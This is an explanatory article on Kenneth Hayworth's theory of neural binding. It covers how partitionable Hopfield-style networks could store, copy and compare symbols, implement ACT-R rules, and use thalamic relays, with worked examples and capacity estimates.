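# Kenneth Hayworth's theory of neural binding and symbolic computation in the brain

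## The binding problem and the objection to separate groups of neurons

Kenneth Hayworth is a neuroscientist who maps brains with electron microscopes and argues for preserving them after death. He also has a theory of how networks of neurons could hold a symbol, copy it elsewhere, compare it with another symbol and apply a rule to it, as a computer does with variables. He developed the theory in three works. His 2009 doctoral dissertation at the University of Southern California, *Explicit Encoding of Spatial Relations in the Human Visual System*, explores a model of how vision handles several objects at once. *Dynamically Partitionable Autoassociative Networks as a Solution to the Neural Binding Problem* (Hayworth, 2012) turns that model into a general proposal. *How thalamic relays might orchestrate supervised deep training and symbolic computation in the brain*, a 2018 preprint he wrote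 with Adam Marblestone, adds the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that relays signals to the cortex and between its areas.

All three address the binding problem, the question of how the brain represents which properties belong to which object, or which word fills which role in a sentence.

### Two objects, one set of neurons

Hayworth starts from a premise few neuroscientists dispute, that a brain region represents a simple concept, such as a color, by a pattern of activity across its neurons. That pattern serves as a symbol for the concept. In his example, five neurons represent color and seven represent shape, with 1 for an active neuron and 0 for a silent one. Red is 10001, blue is 01100, circle is 1100000 and square is 0000101. A single red circle is easy to represent, because the color neurons take the pattern 10001 and the shape neurons take 1100000. But when two objects are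 in view, the same neurons have to carry two patterns at once, and the patterns add together.

| Scene | Color neurons | Shape neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Red circle and blue square | 10001 + 01100 = 11101 | 1100000 + 0000101 = 1100101 |
| Blue circle and red square | 01100 + 10001 = 11101 | 1100000 + 0000101 = 1100101 |

The sum 11101 matches neither the pattern for red nor the pattern for blue, a problem the theorist Christoph von der Malsburg calls the "superposition catastrophe". Even if some later stage could unmix the sum and recover "red, blue, circle, square", it could not recover which color goes with which shape, because the two scenes produce exactly the same activity.

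The same problem arises in language. If one group of neurons represents people, "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" both activate John's pattern and Mary's, so the activity doesn't show who loves whom. Reserving a neuron for every possible combination would remove the ambiguity, but there are far too many combinations. Van der Velde and de Kamps (2015), in *The necessity of connection structures in neural models of variable binding*, cite the psychologist George Miller's lower bound of 10^20 sentences of twenty words or fewer, which is about 100 times the age of the universe in seconds. Yet people understand almost any of these sentences at first hearing, at least well enough to answer who did what to whom.

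Feldman (2010), in *The Binding Problem(s)*, treats the visual case and the sentence case as different problems, and the evidence for the two is very uneven. He regards visual feature binding as fairly well understood. The eyes fixate about three times a second, usually on one item of interest, so features that arrive together mostly belong together. Errors appear when experimenters overload the system. People who briefly see a scatter of Ps and Qs report an R that isn't there about 10% of the time, presumably because they combine the tail of a Q with a P. For variable binding, such as assigning John to "subject" and Mary to "object", Feldman found ingenious models but no experimental confirmation of any of them.

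Researchers now dispute even the visual half of the binding problem. In *Beyond binding*, Scholte and de Haan (2025) argue that the visual problem may be an artifact of theory. They attribute it to the assumption that the cortex has one area for color and another for motion. Against this, they note that recordings have repeatedly found neurons and regions that respond to several features at once, and that artificial neural networks recognize objects without a separate binding step. Arnold (2026), in *Suggestions that there is no visual binding problem ignore evidence*, replies with cases where binding goes systematically wrong. In one display, red and green dots drift in opposite directions, and the pairing of color with direction in the periphery is the reverse of the pairing in the center. People looking at the center can see the peripheral dots with the center's pairing. This error would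 be hard to explain if vision did not have to bind color to motion.

This matters less for Hayworth's purposes than one might expect. Neurons that respond jointly to red and round would help to distinguish the two scenes in the table, but they would not help with "John loves Mary", because John and the role of subject are not features that go together in nature.

### Two spotlights

The most obvious remedy, which Hayworth calls the anatomical binding hypothesis, is to give each object its own neurons. The color group X and shape group Y are replaced by four groups, X₁ and Y₁ for the first object and X₂ and Y₂ for the second. "Red circle and blue square" becomes 10001; 1100000; 01100; 0000101, and the other scene gives a different string. A programmer would likewise store the colors of object 1 and object 2 in separate variables, each in its own memory register.

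Hayworth makes the idea concrete by building it into the standard account of object recognition, in which a hierarchy of cells processes the image. Each cell in the first layer detects a simple feature at one place, such as an edge at a particular angle. Cells in the next layer combine signals from neighboring places, so they respond to the edge anywhere within a larger patch. The two steps repeat with more complicated features and larger patches until the final layer signals the color and shape of an object wherever it lies in view. Several objects at once would mix their features together in the final layer, so the account includes a spotlight of attention that lets only one part of the image drive the upper layers. When the spotlight contains a single object, there is no binding problem, because the color and shape signaled in the final layer must both belong to that object.

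Hayworth's model, called Multiple Slots Multiple Spotlights, doubles this machinery. One hierarchy with its own spotlight drives X₁ and Y₁, and a second hierarchy with a second spotlight drives X₂ and Y₂. To support the second spotlight, Hayworth cites several experiments in which people attended to two separate places at once.

He also counts some brain-imaging results in the model's favor. Hayworth, Lescroart and Biederman (2011), in *Neural encoding of relative position*, ran four experiments with fMRI adaptation, in which a region's response weakens when a stimulus repeats and recovers when something the region encodes changes. Participants viewed minimal scenes of two objects, such as an elephant above a bus. Some changes swapped the objects' relative positions, putting the bus above the elephant. Others moved the objects by a physically equivalent amount but kept their relation. Swapping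 the positions produced a larger recovery in the anterior part of the lateral occipital complex, an area of visual cortex that responds to objects.

This is decent evidence against a "bag of features", a code that lists what is in the scene but not how it is arranged. It is weaker evidence for slots, because any scheme that explicitly encodes which object is on top predicts the same recovery. One such scheme, which Biederman had published with John Hummel in 1992, binds features by the timing of neural firing and does not require a second set of neurons.

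### Why theorists rejected it

Hayworth says that most theoretical neuroscientists would immediately dismiss the two-spotlight model, and he thinks their two objections do defeat its simple form.

One objection concerns wiring. In a computer, the seventh bit of one register corresponds to the seventh bit of every other register, because an engineer connected them that way. Copying, comparing and adding all depend on this match. Brains wire themselves through development and learning. X₁ and X₂ sit at the ends of two hierarchies that organized themselves separately, and they probably do not even contain the same number of cells. If red is 10001 on X₁, it could be almost any pattern on X₂. There is then no way to line up the two groups neuron by neuron, and so no obvious way for the rest of the brain to find out whether two objects have the same color. (This is an argument from what development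 could plausibly achieve. It does not rest on a measurement of two such groups.)

Hayworth considers the other objection more important. Suppose a child looks at a red object with spotlight 1 while a parent says "red". Learning strengthens the connections from the active neurons in X₁ to motor neurons that control speech, and after enough practice the pattern 10001 on X₁ makes the child say "red". If the child then looks at a red object with spotlight 2, the connections from X₂ to the speech neurons have not been strengthened, because X₂ was silent during the lessons, and its pattern for red is different anyway. So the child can name the color of an object seen with spotlight 1 but not with spotlight 2.

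The problem extends beyond naming colors. On the usual view in neuroscience, a pattern gets its meaning only from learned associations like these. If X₁'s red and X₂'s red have different associations, they are two unrelated symbols that happen to have the same cause. Hummel and colleagues call the missing property role-filler independence, which means that a symbol must mean the same thing whichever role it fills. Without it, whatever a person learned about Mary as the object of a sentence would not carry over to sentences in which she is the subject.

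### The rival answers

Many theorists concluded that there must be only one set of neurons for each kind of property, which represents different objects at different moments. In this scheme, called binding by synchrony, the color and shape neurons alternate between representing "red circle" and "blue square", and neurons that fire together represent properties of the same object. This gives role-filler independence, because there is only one pattern for red. The best-known version for sentences is Shruti, a model by Lokendra Shastri and Venkat Ajjanagadde. To infer from "John gives Mary a book" that Mary owns a book, its node for John fires in step with the node for giver, Mary with recipient, and book with the object given. Feldman thought synchrony was the only candidate for binding in new sentences. Van der Velde and de Kamps reply that synchrony has no effect until another neuron detects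 it. In Shruti, the detector is a node dedicated to one fact, and "Mary gives John a book" would need a different node, so these detectors don't help with new sentences.

Scholte and de Haan judge that recent physiological findings have largely refuted the synchrony explanation of binding in vision. In their account, synchrony at 30 to 70 cycles per second is too weak to link neurons in different regions, or even neurons more than a few millimeters apart in one region, and cortical neurons sum their inputs equally well when these are spread over as much as 100 milliseconds. Hayworth objects on more practical grounds that theorists have good models of how networks learn, store and recall "flat" patterns, plain strings of active and silent neurons like those in the table, but have had much more difficulty modeling patterns that alternate.

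Van der Velde and de Kamps have their own proposal, the neural blackboard. Each word has one group of neurons in a fixed location. A separate stock of neuron groups acts as the blackboard, with places for nouns and places for verbs, and connections between them that control circuits can open and close. To represent "John loves Mary", the network temporarily links John to one noun place, Mary to another and "loves" to a verb place. It then joins the first noun place to the verb as agent and the second as the thing acted on. To answer a question such as "Whom does John love?", the network sends activity along the open links until it reaches Mary. It can represent a new sentence using only existing connections. The second objection to anatomical binding does not apply, since John's neurons are the same in every role. However, the design requires a great deal of prearranged switching circuitry.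 Van der Velde and de Kamps defend it by noting that the brain resembles a small-world network, in which short chains of connections link almost any two points. Such a network makes the blackboard possible, but it also makes many other architectures possible.

Vector binding keeps a single set of units and changes the arithmetic. In *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, Smolensky has each unit compute the product of one feature of the role and one feature of the filler, then adds up the results for all the role-filler pairs. Let subject be (1, 0) and object (0, 1), John (1, 1) and Mary (1, −1). "John loves Mary" gives a grid of four units with the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). "Mary loves John" gives (1, −1) and (1, 1), so the sum preserves who does what. But with roles this simple, each row is a separate group for one role, and both rows use the same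 code, which is the neuron-to-neuron match that the wiring objection rules out. Realistic versions spread each binding over many units. Chris Eliasmith's group uses circular convolution, which combines two vectors into a third of the same length, and the same connections that bind "subject" to "dog" will bind it to "cat". Marcus, Marblestone and Dean (2014) say in *Frequently Asked Questions for: The Atoms of Neural Computation* that it is unclear whether the brain contains the precise connections this needs.

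Another problem with multiplication is that the overlap between two products equals the overlap of the roles times the overlap of the fillers. If the patterns for cactus and penguin have nothing in common, neither do the patterns for "fuzzy cactus" and "fuzzy penguin", even though both are fuzzy. In *Tensors and compositionality in neural systems*, Martin and Doumas (2019) report a simulation and two behavioral experiments in which tensor products failed to keep variable and value independent, while human behavior did keep them independent.

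In 2014 Marcus and colleagues listed Hayworth's proposal alongside synchrony, vector binding and a scheme in which activity in one part of the prefrontal cortex serves as a pointer to another part. They were still looking for experiments that could distinguish between these mechanisms.

### Networks that complete patterns

Hayworth returns to anatomical binding by using an autoassociative network, whose connections store patterns and can restore a whole pattern from part of it. John Hopfield's 1982 model is the standard example.

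A toy version has four neurons, each on (+) or off (−), and two stored patterns: A is ++−− and B is +−+−. For each pattern, the learning rule adds one unit of excitation to the connection between two neurons if their states match, and one unit of inhibition if they differ. Neurons 1 and 4 differ in both patterns, as do neurons 2 and 3, so each pair ends up with an inhibitory connection of strength 2. All the other pairs match in one pattern and differ in the other, so their connections cancel to zero.

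Now set the first two neurons to ++ and leave the other two blank. Neuron 1 drives neuron 4 off, neuron 2 drives neuron 3 off, and the network arrives at ++−−, which is A. Start with +− instead. Neuron 1 again drives neuron 4 off, but neuron 2 is off, which in this arithmetic reverses its effect and drives neuron 3 on. The result is +−+−, or B. In either case the activity then stays put, because every neuron's input agrees with the state it is already in. A state into which a network settles and in which it stays is an attractor. (The rule also creates two attractors nobody asked for, the mirror images of A and B with on and off exchanged.)

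The two halves of a stored pattern don't have to resemble each other. In pattern A, ++ on the first pair of neurons goes with −− on the second only because the network learned them together. Hayworth's answer to the binding problem, the dynamically partitionable autoassociative network (DPAAN), applies this to the separate groups of neurons. The pattern for red in one group and the different pattern for red in another become parts of a single attractor.

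## How the network stores, copies and compares symbols

A symbol in a DPAAN is a piece of a network-wide attractor, so the same symbol, such as red, can be the pattern 10001 in one group of neurons and 0110100 in another.

### A universal translator

Hayworth compares neural codes to languages. The color neurons behind spotlight 1 have one pattern for red, which he likens to the Spanish "rojo". The neurons that control speech have a different pattern, like the French "rouge", and the color neurons behind spotlight 2 have a third, like the German "rot". Learned connections between two groups translate one group's code into the other's.

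He first considers connecting both color groups directly to the speech neurons. The child would learn the word "red" only while both spotlights were on the same object, so the two sets of connections would always learn together. This would give role-filler independence, but it scales badly. Hayworth expects a realistic brain model to have dozens of modules for perception, movement and thought. Thirty modules that all communicated with each other would need 870 one-way routes. Each module would have to become a "language savant" that could translate the codes of all the modules it dealt with, and each new word would require training every route at once.

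The DPAAN is meant to be a "universal translator" between the modules. Each module connects to its own part of one central network and has to learn only the translation between its own code and that part's. A reviewer of the paper pointed out that the connections inside the central network are in effect the language savants again. Hayworth accepts this, but replies that these connections all come from the same training on network-wide patterns, so the translations cannot become inconsistent with each other. This resolves the concern about consistency but doesn't reduce the number of connections, which is the design's most serious difficulty.

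### Slots and symbols

A DPAAN has K slots. Slot k contains Nₖ neurons, and slots can differ in size. Every neuron connects to every other, and wᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection to neuron i from neuron j. The network stores L patterns, P¹ to Pᴸ, one for each symbol. Pₖˡ is the piece of pattern l that falls on slot k, and xₖ is the slot's current activity. Slot k holds symbol l when xₖ = Pₖˡ, whatever the rest of the network is doing. If P² means blue, slot 3 holds blue when its activity is P₃², and slot 5 holds blue when its activity is P₅². The two pieces can have different lengths.

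To partition the network, control circuits set every connection between slots to zero and leave the connections within each slot at their trained strengths. Each slot is then a separate, small autoassociative network. If it is large enough, it still has all L attractors, so it can hold any symbol while neighboring slots hold different ones.

The four-neuron network from the previous section is too small to divide into slots. If neurons 1 and 2 form one slot and neurons 3 and 4 form another, the only nonzero connections, which join neuron 1 to neuron 4 and neuron 2 to neuron 3, both cross the boundary. Partitioning the network therefore leaves neither slot with any connections to hold its pattern in place.

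### Learning a symbol

In Hayworth's visual example, slots 1 and 2 hold the color and shape of the object in spotlight 1, slots 3 and 4 hold those of the object in spotlight 2, and slot 5 drives speech. The network starts with a stock of stored patterns that have no meaning yet. Hayworth assumes this stock exists and does not model how a brain would build it or pick an unused pattern.

When the child first sees a red object and hears the word "red", both spotlights lock onto the object. All the DPAAN's connections are on, and the whole network goes into an unused pattern, say P¹. Three smaller association networks then learn links that make P¹ the symbol for red from then on. One links the color neurons of spotlight 1 to slot 1's piece of P¹, another links the color neurons of spotlight 2 to slot 3's piece, and the third links slot 5's piece to the motor pattern for saying "red". The association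 networks for shape do not change, because the lesson is about color.

Hayworth insists that both spotlights be on the same object during all training. If spotlight 2 were elsewhere, its color neurons would learn nothing about P¹ or would learn the wrong association, and the old objection would return at the entrance to the DPAAN. An occasional lapse seems repairable, though. The next time both spotlights fell on something red, slot 1 could copy its symbol to slot 3, and the color neurons of spotlight 2 could learn the association there without anyone repeating the word. (The general theory does not require two visual spotlights. Hayworth uses them as a concrete case of a system with several slots.)

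### Copying a symbol

Now suppose the child sees a red square with spotlight 2 and wants to name its color. The symbol is in slot 3 and has to get to slot 5. Transfer takes four steps:

1. Blank slot 5, so that its neurons have no activity.
2. Switch on the connections from slot 3 to slot 5, but not those in the other direction.
3. Let slot 5 settle.
4. Switch the connections off again. Slot 5's internal connections keep the symbol in place.

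Step 2 restores part of the original network, with slot 3 fixed in its piece of the red attractor. Like any autoassociative network, the network then completes the pattern, which puts slot 5 into its own piece of the red attractor. The speech neurons learned that piece in the original lesson, so the child can say "red" even if every earlier red object was named from slot 1. The neurons in slots 3 and 5 don't need to match one for one.

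Suppose each slot has 100 neurons, each either +1 or −1, and the network stores four random symbols with the Hopfield rule from the four-neuron example. When slot 3 holds red, each neuron in slot 5 gets a push of 100 toward its state in red. The other three symbols also push it, but slot 3's activity resembles them only by chance, so their combined push is typically about 17 in either direction. Nearly every neuron in slot 5 therefore takes the correct state immediately.

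### Comparing two symbols

The system also has to detect whether two slots hold the same symbol. In a DPAAN this means asking whether their two patterns are pieces of the same attractor. Hayworth uses the energy function that Hopfield defined for the whole network:

E = −½ Σ wᵢⱼ xᵢ xⱼ, summed over all i and j with i ≠ j

An excitatory connection lowers the energy when its two neurons are in the same state, and an inhibitory connection lowers it when they are in different states. Stored patterns agree with most of the network's connections, so their energy is low. To compare slots k and k′, Hayworth counts only the connections that run between them, in both directions. Hopfield connections have the same strength both ways, so his formula simplifies to:

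Eₖₖ′ = −2 Σ wᵢⱼ xᵢ xⱼ, with i in slot k and j in slot k′

An equality detector for the two slots turns on when Eₖₖ′ falls below a threshold.

The same illustrative network has 100 × 100 = 10,000 pairs of neurons between two slots. If both slots hold red, the part of each connection that came from storing red contributes +1 to the sum, for a total of 10,000, and the energy is about −20,000. The other three symbols shift this by only a few hundred. If slot 1 holds red and slot 3 holds blue, the energy averages about 0, with a typical spread of about 2,800. The spread arises because the patterns are random, so slot 3's piece of blue overlaps somewhat with its piece of red, and likewise in slot 1. A threshold of −10,000 therefore separates the two cases well, and the separation improves with larger slots.

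The test works the same way whichever symbols are compared, so one detector works for every symbol in the vocabulary. It is much less clear how a neuron could carry out the test. Each term in the sum multiplies the strength of a connection by the activity at both ends, whereas the simplest model neuron just adds up its inputs. Partitioning creates another problem, because the system usually needs to compare slots while the connections between them are off. If the formula used the current strengths of those connections, which are zero, the energy would always be zero. A computer program can look up the trained strengths, but a brain would need detectors that had somehow learned the same information separately. Hayworth leaves open how real neurons could learn to do this.

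### The first simulation

Hayworth's first simulation has five slots of 100 neurons each. The program uses the Hopfield rule to store a vocabulary of four random patterns, which represent red, blue, square and circle. The scene contains a red circle in spotlight 1 and a red square in spotlight 2, so slots 1 to 4 start with the patterns for red, circle, red and square. Slot 5 starts blank. The program switches off all connections between slots except those from slot 1 to slot 5.

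At the start, only the detector for slots 1 and 3 is on, because the two objects have the same color. As the network runs, slot 5 settles into its piece of red, and the detectors for slots 1 and 5 and for slots 3 and 5 also turn on. The other detectors stay off, and slots 1 to 4 keep their contents.

So copying and comparing both work, at least in a small network with clean inputs. Hayworth left out the two visual hierarchies and the association networks that would link them to the slots, reasoning that earlier simulations had shown how such components could work. The program puts exact stored patterns into the first four slots, so those slots have no errors to correct. It does not test whether two hierarchies that developed separately would reliably activate the same symbol for the same color, which the theory requires as much as it requires transfer.

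### How many symbols fit in a slot

Four symbols are few for 100 neurons. A Hopfield network can store only a limited number of symbols because each additional one adds to the interference that contributed 17 against 100 in the transfer example, while the push toward the correct state stays the same. *Spectral Inference Methods on Sparse Graphs* (2016) gives Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky's classic result that a large, fully connected network can store about 0.138 random patterns per neuron. For a slot of 100 neurons, that is about 14 symbols. The largest vocabulary in Hayworth's later simulations is 11 symbols, which is fairly close to the limit.

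The number of symbols the DPAAN can store depends on the size of each slot, because each slot must hold every symbol by itself once the connections between slots are off. Adding slots therefore does not enlarge the vocabulary. Suppose a person needs 50,000 symbols, a round number for the words and concepts an adult knows. At 0.138 patterns per neuron, each slot needs about 360,000 neurons. A human brain has enough neurons for this, but in a fully connected slot each neuron would also need about 360,000 incoming connections from its own slot, and as many again from every other slot.

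Eichler, Kruse and colleagues (2025), in *Synaptic transmission in supragranular layers of the human cortex*, cite an estimate of 20,000 to 30,000 excitatory synapses on the dominant type of neuron in the upper layers of the human cortex. For rodents the figure is about 10,000. Even a single human slot would therefore need 12 to 18 times as many connections per neuron as the human estimate allows.

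Hayworth doesn't commit to the Hopfield rule, and other kinds of network have very different limits. Each estimate in the table is scaled to 50,000 symbols and includes only connections within one slot.

| Type of network | Patterns stored per connection onto each neuron | Connections needed per neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Classic Hopfield, half the neurons active | 0.138 | 360,000 |
| Hopfield with a better learning rule | 1 | 50,000 |
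| Sparse code, 2% of neurons active | 3 | 17,000 |
| Spiking neurons with background activity | 0.01 | 5,000,000 |

*Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* (2024) describes the better learning rule, which removes the interference by correcting for the overlap between stored patterns. Even with this rule, a human neuron would still have too few connections.

Sparse coding looks more promising, because two patterns rarely interfere if only a few neurons are active in each. In *A quantitative theory of the functions of the hippocampal CA3 network*, Rolls (2013) estimates how many patterns, p, can be stored in a part of the hippocampus that he regards as an autoassociative memory. His formula is p ≈ kC / (a ln(1/a)), where C is the number of modifiable connections onto each neuron from others in the network, a is roughly the fraction of neurons active in a pattern, and k is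 about 0.2 to 0.3. In the rat, C is about 12,000, so with 2% of neurons active the formula gives about 36,000 patterns. The network doesn't have to be fully connected. In the rat, each of these neurons connects to only about 2% of the others.

On this estimate, 50,000 symbols would take about 17,000 connections per neuron, which fits within the human range but leaves few connections for transfer. Rolls has a similar formula for one-way associations between two groups, and at 2% activity it gives about 3,900 connections per neuron for each slot that can send symbols directly. After storing the symbols, a neuron with 30,000 synapses would have room for about three such slots, far short of the dozens of modules Hayworth has in mind. This limit may be too strict, since the receiving slot can clean up an imperfect copy, and a symbol could also travel through intermediate slots in extra steps.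 Still, the estimate suggests that a brain-sized DPAAN could not connect every slot directly to every other, as the formal definition requires.

Roudi and Latham (2007), in *A Balanced Memory Network*, found a much lower limit of about 0.01 memories per excitatory connection, so a neuron with 30,000 synapses could support about 300 symbols. They modeled separate excitatory and inhibitory neurons that, like cortical neurons, fire irregularly and stay weakly active even when no memory is in use. They then checked the mathematics with simulations of 10,000 to 30,000 spiking neurons. Sparse coding didn't help much, because the large gain found in simpler models occurs only without background activity. Their model is more realistic than the one behind the classic limit, but they explored a limited range of settings, so such a network may be able to exceed 0.01.

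Three hundred symbols would be enough for colors and shapes, but not for a vocabulary. A DPAAN could represent more words by spreading each one over two slots, since two slots with 300 symbols each can form 90,000 pairs. Every copy and comparison would then involve both slots. Hayworth does not propose this, but nothing in his design rules it out.

Newer associative memories can store far more patterns than any of these. In one family, the number of patterns grows with the cube of the number of neurons, because the energy depends on groups of four neurons instead of pairs. *Neuron–astrocyte associative memory* proposes that astrocytes, cells that surround synapses, could provide the extra interactions in a real brain. It isn't obvious how to partition such a network, since a single interaction could involve neurons in several slots.

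The classic limit also assumes that the stored patterns are unrelated to each other. *Simplicial Hopfield networks* (2023) notes that capacity falls when they are correlated. A DPAAN's patterns can be random, and so meet this assumption, because they exist before they acquire meanings. But random symbols carry no information about similarity. The symbols for crimson and scarlet would be no more alike than those for crimson and Tuesday, and an equality detector would treat both pairs as different. Information about how close two colors are would have to come from the visual modules.

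For control, a DPAAN with K slots also needs K(K − 1)/2 equality detectors, one for each pair of slots, and K(K − 1) transfer control neurons, one for each direction between each pair. Five slots need 10 detectors and 20 transfer neurons, and fifty slots need 1,225 and 2,450. These numbers grow with the square of K but remain tiny compared with the number of neurons in the brain. Controlling enough connections with each unit is harder. In the simulation, one transfer neuron switches a block of 10,000 connections. With 360,000 neurons in each slot and full connectivity, it would have to switch about 130 billion connections at once, without disturbing those within either slot.

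## From copying and comparing to rules, ACT-R and brain circuits

Copying and comparing symbols are enough to carry out simple if-then rules. Hayworth demonstrates this with a puzzle: "John loves Mary. Mary loves Sam. John is jealous of who?" Anyone who can answer "Sam" can also answer when the names change, and the network must be able to do this too.

### A rule in one neuron

The network has six slots. Slots 1 and 2 hold the lover and the loved person in the first sentence, and slots 3 and 4 hold those in the second. Slot 5 holds the person the question is about, and slot 6 holds the symbol "who", which marks the gap to fill. In the puzzle, the slots start as John, Mary, Mary, Sam, John and "who". The jealousy rule copies slot 4 to slot 6 if four conditions hold:

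- Slots 1 and 5 match, so the question is about the first lover.
- Slots 2 and 3 match, so the second sentence is about the person he loves.
- Slots 1 and 4 do not match, so that person loves someone else.
- Slot 6 holds "who".

The equality detectors cover the first three conditions. For the fourth, Hayworth adds a symbol detector, a neuron that turns on when a particular slot holds a particular symbol. The rule is a single neuron that adds up its inputs and fires if the total reaches a threshold. It could have a weight of +1 from each detector that must be on, −1 from the detector that must be off, and a threshold of 3. When it fires, it activates the transfer control neuron that switches on the connections from slot 4 to slot 6.

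| Sentences and question | 1 = 5 | 2 = 3 | 1 = 4 | "who" in 6 | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John loves Mary, Mary loves Sam, John is jealous of who? | +1 | +1 | 0 | +1 | 3 | Sam |
| Fry loves Leela, Leela loves Zap, Fry is jealous of who? | +1 | +1 | 0 | +1 | 3 | Zap |
| John loves Mary, Mary loves John, John is jealous of who? | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | 2 | No transfer |
| John loves Mary, Leela loves Fry, John is jealous of who? | +1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | 2 | No transfer |

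The rule works for any names because neither the equality detectors nor the transfer depends on which names the slots hold. Hayworth's simulation has a vocabulary of eight names and "who". A network that recognized only specific combinations of names would have to learn 336 combinations (8 × 7 × 6) to cover every case with three different people, and it would still fail on a ninth name. Hayworth's simulated network applied the rule when it should and left the slots unchanged otherwise.

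The rule is less general about the order in which the facts arrive. If "Mary loves Sam" comes first and "John loves Mary" second, slots 1 and 5 no longer match and the rule neuron does not fire. A second rule neuron would have to cover that order. The six slots also hold only names, so the network could not distinguish "John hates Mary" from "John loves Mary". Adding more slots, with symbol detectors for the verbs, would fix this.

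Hayworth wrote in 2012 that it is notoriously difficult to train neural systems to implement rules of this kind. He wired this rule's conditions by hand, which shows that a network can carry out the rule but not how a brain would acquire it. Large language models, which are trained neural networks, now routinely answer questions like this, though no one built slots or equality detectors into them.

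### Counting from two to seven

Hayworth's more ambitious test uses ACT-R, the psychologist John Anderson's model of the human mind. ACT-R divides the mind into modules for vision, movement, goals, memory and so on. Each module communicates through a few buffers, or slots, that hold one symbol each. A central module stores if-then rules, called productions. A production can require that a slot hold a certain symbol or that two slots match, and it can then write a symbol, copy one, or request a fact from memory. Facts, called chunks, are short lists of symbols.

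ACT-R's modules run in parallel, but only one production fires at a time. If several match, the one with the highest activation fires. Activation depends on how often and how successfully the system has used a production. The chosen production copies symbols into the memory slots, memory fills in whatever is missing, and further copying may follow. By fitting the model to human response times, Anderson estimated that the whole cycle takes about 50 milliseconds. Psychologists have used sequences of these cycles to model tasks from visual search to language understanding. Hayworth says neuroscientists mostly ignored ACT-R because its slots and copying operations looked too much like a computer's.

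The DPAAN's slots are the neural counterparts of ACT-R's buffers, and its rule neurons are the counterparts of ACT-R's productions. Matching is fast because all the rule neurons add up their inputs at the same time, so having more rules doesn't slow it down.

Hayworth built one of the simplest ACT-R models, the Count Model, which counts from one number to another. Its 700 neurons are divided into seven slots of 100. Four slots describe the goal: the type of task, the starting number, the final number and the current count. The other three belong to memory and hold a type of fact, a number and the number after it. The vocabulary has 11 symbols: the numbers one to eight, "count-from" for the task, "count-order" for the type of fact, and "nil" for an unset value. Memory contains seven facts, from "two comes after one" to "eight comes after seven".

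Counting uses three productions. "Start" fires when the task is "count-from" and the count is "nil". It copies the starting number into both the count slot and memory's first number slot, writes "count-order" into memory's type slot, and requests the next number. "Increment" copies that next number into the count slot and the first number slot, then requests another. "Stop" fires when the count equals the final number.

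| Cycle | Production | Count | Memory's first number | Memory's second number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the run | None | nil | nil | nil |
| 1 | Start | two | two | three |
| 2 | Increment | three | three | four |
| 3 | Increment | four | four | five |
| 4 | Increment | five | five | six |
| 5 | Increment | six | six | seven |
| 6 | Increment | seven | seven | eight |
| 7 | Stop | seven | seven | eight |

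The "increment" neuron has four inputs and a threshold of 3. It receives +1 if the task is "count-from", +1 if memory's type slot holds "count-order", +1 if the count matches memory's first number, and −1 if the count matches the final number. From two to six, the total is 3 and the neuron fires. At seven, the negative input reduces the total to 2, so "increment" stops firing and "stop" fires. The "count-order" condition keeps the model from incrementing too early. Before the run, the count and the first number are both "nil", so they match, but without "count-order" the total is only 2.

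The simulation produced the same sequence as the original ACT-R program, but Hayworth again wired the productions by hand, and he replaced the neural memory with a look-up table. The paper did not cover ACT-R's methods for learning new productions. The simulation also runs in abstract time steps, so it doesn't show whether real neurons could finish a cycle in 50 milliseconds. A neuron that fires 20 times a second produces only one spike in that time.

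The look-up table avoids a problem that Hayworth's proposed neural memory would face. That memory is a second set of connections among the three memory slots. It has to be separate from the DPAAN's own connections, because those would complete "three" in one slot with "three" in the next, and the memory has to complete it with "four". If the Hopfield rule stored the seven facts in this second set, the slot holding "count-order" would push the blank slot toward all seven answers equally, because every fact contains "count-order". The slot holding "three" would add a push toward "four" alone. Each neuron in the blank slot would then get a push of 200 toward its state in "four" and a combined push from the six wrong answers that is typically about 245 in either direction. Nearly a quarter of the neurons would start in the wrong state, and the slot's internal connections would have to correct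 them. A different learning rule could reduce this interference, but the published simulation doesn't test one.

### The basal ganglia and the thalamus

ACT-R researchers had already matched several modules to brain regions. They linked the visual buffer to the fusiform gyrus on the underside of the brain, and the memory buffer to part of the prefrontal cortex. They linked the store of productions to the basal ganglia, a group of structures beneath the cortex that, in their view, route information between cortical areas. Hayworth thought nobody had explained what "routing" meant at the level of neurons. He proposed that long-range connections join the cortical areas into one large autoassociative network, and that the basal ganglia switch blocks of those connections on and off.

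The 2012 paper does not explain how the basal ganglia would do the switching. Their output reaches the cortex mainly through the thalamus, so they have no obvious way to control a connection that runs directly between cortical areas. In their 2018 preprint, Hayworth and Marblestone suggest a more workable arrangement, in which symbols travel from one cortical slot to another through relays in the thalamus. Opening a relay copies the symbol, and closing it isolates the two slots.

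In their model the same relays also help to train the networks that turn sensory input into symbols. The training method, contrastive Hebbian learning, compares two states of one network. In the free state, the input neurons hold an image, say of a red object, and the rest of the network settles on its own answer. In the taught state, the input stays the same but an outside signal holds the output neurons in the correct pattern. Each connection then changes according to the difference:

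Δwᵢⱼ = η (xᵢxⱼ in the taught state − xᵢxⱼ in the free state)

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are the activities of the two neurons, and η sets the speed of learning. Suppose neuron j is at +1 in both states, while output neuron i settles at −1 but should be at +1. The product xᵢxⱼ is +1 in the taught state and −1 in the free state, so the connection strengthens by 2η. Once the network gets the answer right unaided, the two products are equal and the connection stops changing. The method can train several layers because connections also run backward from the output, so the correct answer affects the middle layers.

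A relay can supply the outside signal. While the relay is closed, the input network determines what the slot holds. When the relay opens, it can hold the slot in the correct symbol, which might come from another slot that has just received the word "red". In principle, this addresses a gap in the 2012 simulations, which assumed that two separately developed visual hierarchies would activate the same symbol for the same color.

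Hayworth and Marblestone also add a simple model of the hippocampus, a brain structure important for forming memories. The model stores snapshots of what several slots hold at one moment. These snapshots are much like ACT-R chunks, so the hippocampus could do what the look-up table did in the Count Model.

### What experiments on the thalamus show

The pathways that the 2018 model needs do exist. *The role of transthalamic pathways in perception* (Koster and Mo, 2026) describes routes from the deep layers of one cortical area to the thalamus and on to another cortical area. In the forward direction, from primary areas to higher ones, both steps use strong synapses that reliably transmit signals. The signals come from largely different neurons than the direct connections between the two areas do, which suggests that the two routes carry different information. Most of the detailed evidence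 comes from mice.

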